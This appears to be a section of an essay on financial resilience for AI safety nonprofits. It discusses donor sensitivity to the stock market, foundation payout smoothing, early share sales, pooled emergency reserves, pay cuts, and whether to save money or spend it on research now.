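Americans' giving rises and falls with the stock market, but by much less. *The Impact of the Great Recession* (2015), a student thesis, reports the economist John List's finding that a 1% rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, predicts 0.19% more giving the next year. The index fell by about 38% in 2008, which would predict a fall in giving of about 7% in 2009. The actual fall was 6.5%.

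Donors also seem to react more to good years than to bad ones. List and Peysakhovich (2011), in *Charitable donations are more responsive to stock market booms than busts*, found this pattern in individual giving from 1968 to 2007, a period that ends just before the financial crisis.

But most of these donors were ordinary households living on wages, while AI safety depends on a few very rich people. *Economic Effects on Million Dollar Giving* (Osili, Ackerman and Li, 2014) counted publicly announced gifts of $1 million or more. When the S&P 500 rose by 100 points, individuals made about 17 more such gifts in the same quarter, compared with an average of about 148. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, they made 42 fewer. Foundations tended to give more of these gifts in recessions. The count misses private gifts and doesn't measure how large the gifts were, but it suggests that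 money already in a foundation is safer than money an engineer at Anthropic plans to give next year.

Foundations' assets fell by more than 17% in 2008, during the financial crisis, but their giving fell by 8.4% in 2009, to $42.9 billion, according to the Foundation Center's *Highlights of Foundation Yearbook*. That was still the largest drop in giving on record, according to the Center's *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (2010). After losing about a fifth of its assets, the Gates Foundation raised its payout rate, the percentage of its assets it gives away each year. Ten other large foundations planned to raise theirs or to cut their own costs, for instance by freezing salaries, according to a notice published by Atlantic Philanthropies.

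Some foundations softened the blow with a simple rule. They set each year's budget from their average assets over several years. A foundation that gives away 5% of its assets and falls from $10 billion to $4 billion would pay out as follows, leaving aside later gains and the grants themselves:

| | 5% of current assets | 5% of the three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | $500m | $500m |
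| First year after | $200m | $400m |
| Second year | $200m | $300m |
| Third year | $200m | $200m |

The average gives grantees two years to prepare for the cut, though it doesn't prevent it. To do this, the foundation has to give away 10% of its remaining assets in the first year. In a boom, the same rule limits spending and leaves more for later. No large AI safety funder seems to have announced such a rule. A foundation that gives away as little of its wealth as the OpenAI Foundation does could promise a fixed amount instead.

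### Shares sold early

A donor can also sell shares before promising the money. Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares and plans to give $20 million a year for five years. Selling $60 million now and keeping it in cash or short-term government bonds covers the first three years. If the shares then fall by 60%, the donor has $76 million left instead of $40 million and can still pay the first three years in full. If the shares double, the donor has $140 million instead of $200 million.

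The cost is therefore the gain the donor gives up, which matters most to people who think AI shares will rise when safety work is most needed. Selling only enough to cover the next few years of grants is a reasonable compromise, since the rest can still grow. Moskovitz's gradual move out of Meta shows that a large donor can do this over several years. Most Anthropic employees can't start selling until the spring of 2027. Those who promise money to a small group before then could help it by promising dollars rather than a number of shares, though they would then bear the risk of a fall in the share price.

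### Emergency pools

Groups can share reserves as well as hold their own. Suppose 20 groups each have a 5% chance per year of losing their main funder, and any group that does would need $2 million to survive. Separate reserves would have to total $40 million. If the losses were unrelated, a shared pool of $6 million would be enough in about 98 years out of 100, because more than three groups would rarely lose their funders in the same year. If a crash hit all 20, the pool would cover 15% of what they needed.

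A pooled reserve protects groups far better against a funder changing its mind than against a fall in AI shares. It also has to hold cash, and it needs a rule for who qualifies, or groups might save less because they expect a rescue.

The field has several sources of fast funding, though none is a dedicated emergency pool. AISTOF, which has about one full-time employee, has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 to fill urgent gaps. The combined budget for SFF's Speculation Grants has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Lightcone Commons gives some people a budget for immediate grants and recovers the money from the next round. It hopes to run monthly rounds, but its first was running late and it had published no results by 1 November.

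These programmes have mostly spent their money on new opportunities rather than saving it for a crash. Tallinn and Moskovitz also provide much of that money, so emergency funding could shrink in the same month that groups need it.

### Lower pay

Habryka, who considered cutting stipends in 2023, said in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he had not set them higher because well-paid grants might attract people who wanted an easy job with little supervision. But he also thought self-employed researchers needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, taxes and administration, so there is less room to cut stipends.

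A pay cut saves a modest amount. If the $4 million organisation spends 70% of its budget on pay and cuts pay by 15%, it saves $420,000 a year. Its $2 million of reserves would then last 10.1 months instead of 8.6 after losing a funder that provides 70% of its income, or 7.5 months instead of 6.7 if the funder provides 90%. Cutting pay three years before the shock and saving the money would help more, adding about four months to its reserves, but staff would earn less throughout.

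There is little sign that the field has chosen lower pay as a remedy. SFF's organisers are advertising engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. Habryka hoped that growing concern about AI would bring in more people and make lower pay easier, but AI companies have since become richer and can outbid nonprofits by more. A temporary pay cut, agreed in advance and shared by senior staff, would probably cause fewer people to leave than permanently low pay.

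### Saving for a shock or spending now

Reserves, advance payments and pools all set aside money that could be spent on research now. If transformative AI is only a few years away, research done this year may be worth much more than the same research done in three years, because developers would have time to use it. A group that saves its money and then learns that only a year remains can't quickly hire and train the team it decided not to build, even though it can spend its reserves quickly.

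In a simple model, a dollar of research does 1 point of good today. If the group saves the dollar for a year and a funding shock comes, the dollar does 3 points of good because it keeps an experienced team together. If no shock comes, it does less than 1 point because the research is a year late. Saving is worthwhile if the chance of a shock is higher than the figure in the second column.

| Value lost by waiting a year | Chance of a shock needed to justify saving |
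|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% |

The 3 points are a guess, and they should be lower for a group whose staff would easily find other safety jobs. For a group with one dominant funder, a yearly risk of 10% seems plausible if it includes the funder changing its mind as well as a crash. At that risk, the group should save unless waiting a year would reduce the value of its work by more than about 22%. Someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years could reasonably expect a larger loss.

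The model also assumes that the saved dollar would otherwise pay for research this year. That was true of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, when holding money in reserve meant turning down good applications, but it isn't true of a foundation that has many years of grant money invested. If such a foundation pays a grantee three years in advance and keeps its other grants the same, it delays no research. The money moves from the foundation's portfolio, where a crash could halve it, to the grantee's bank account.
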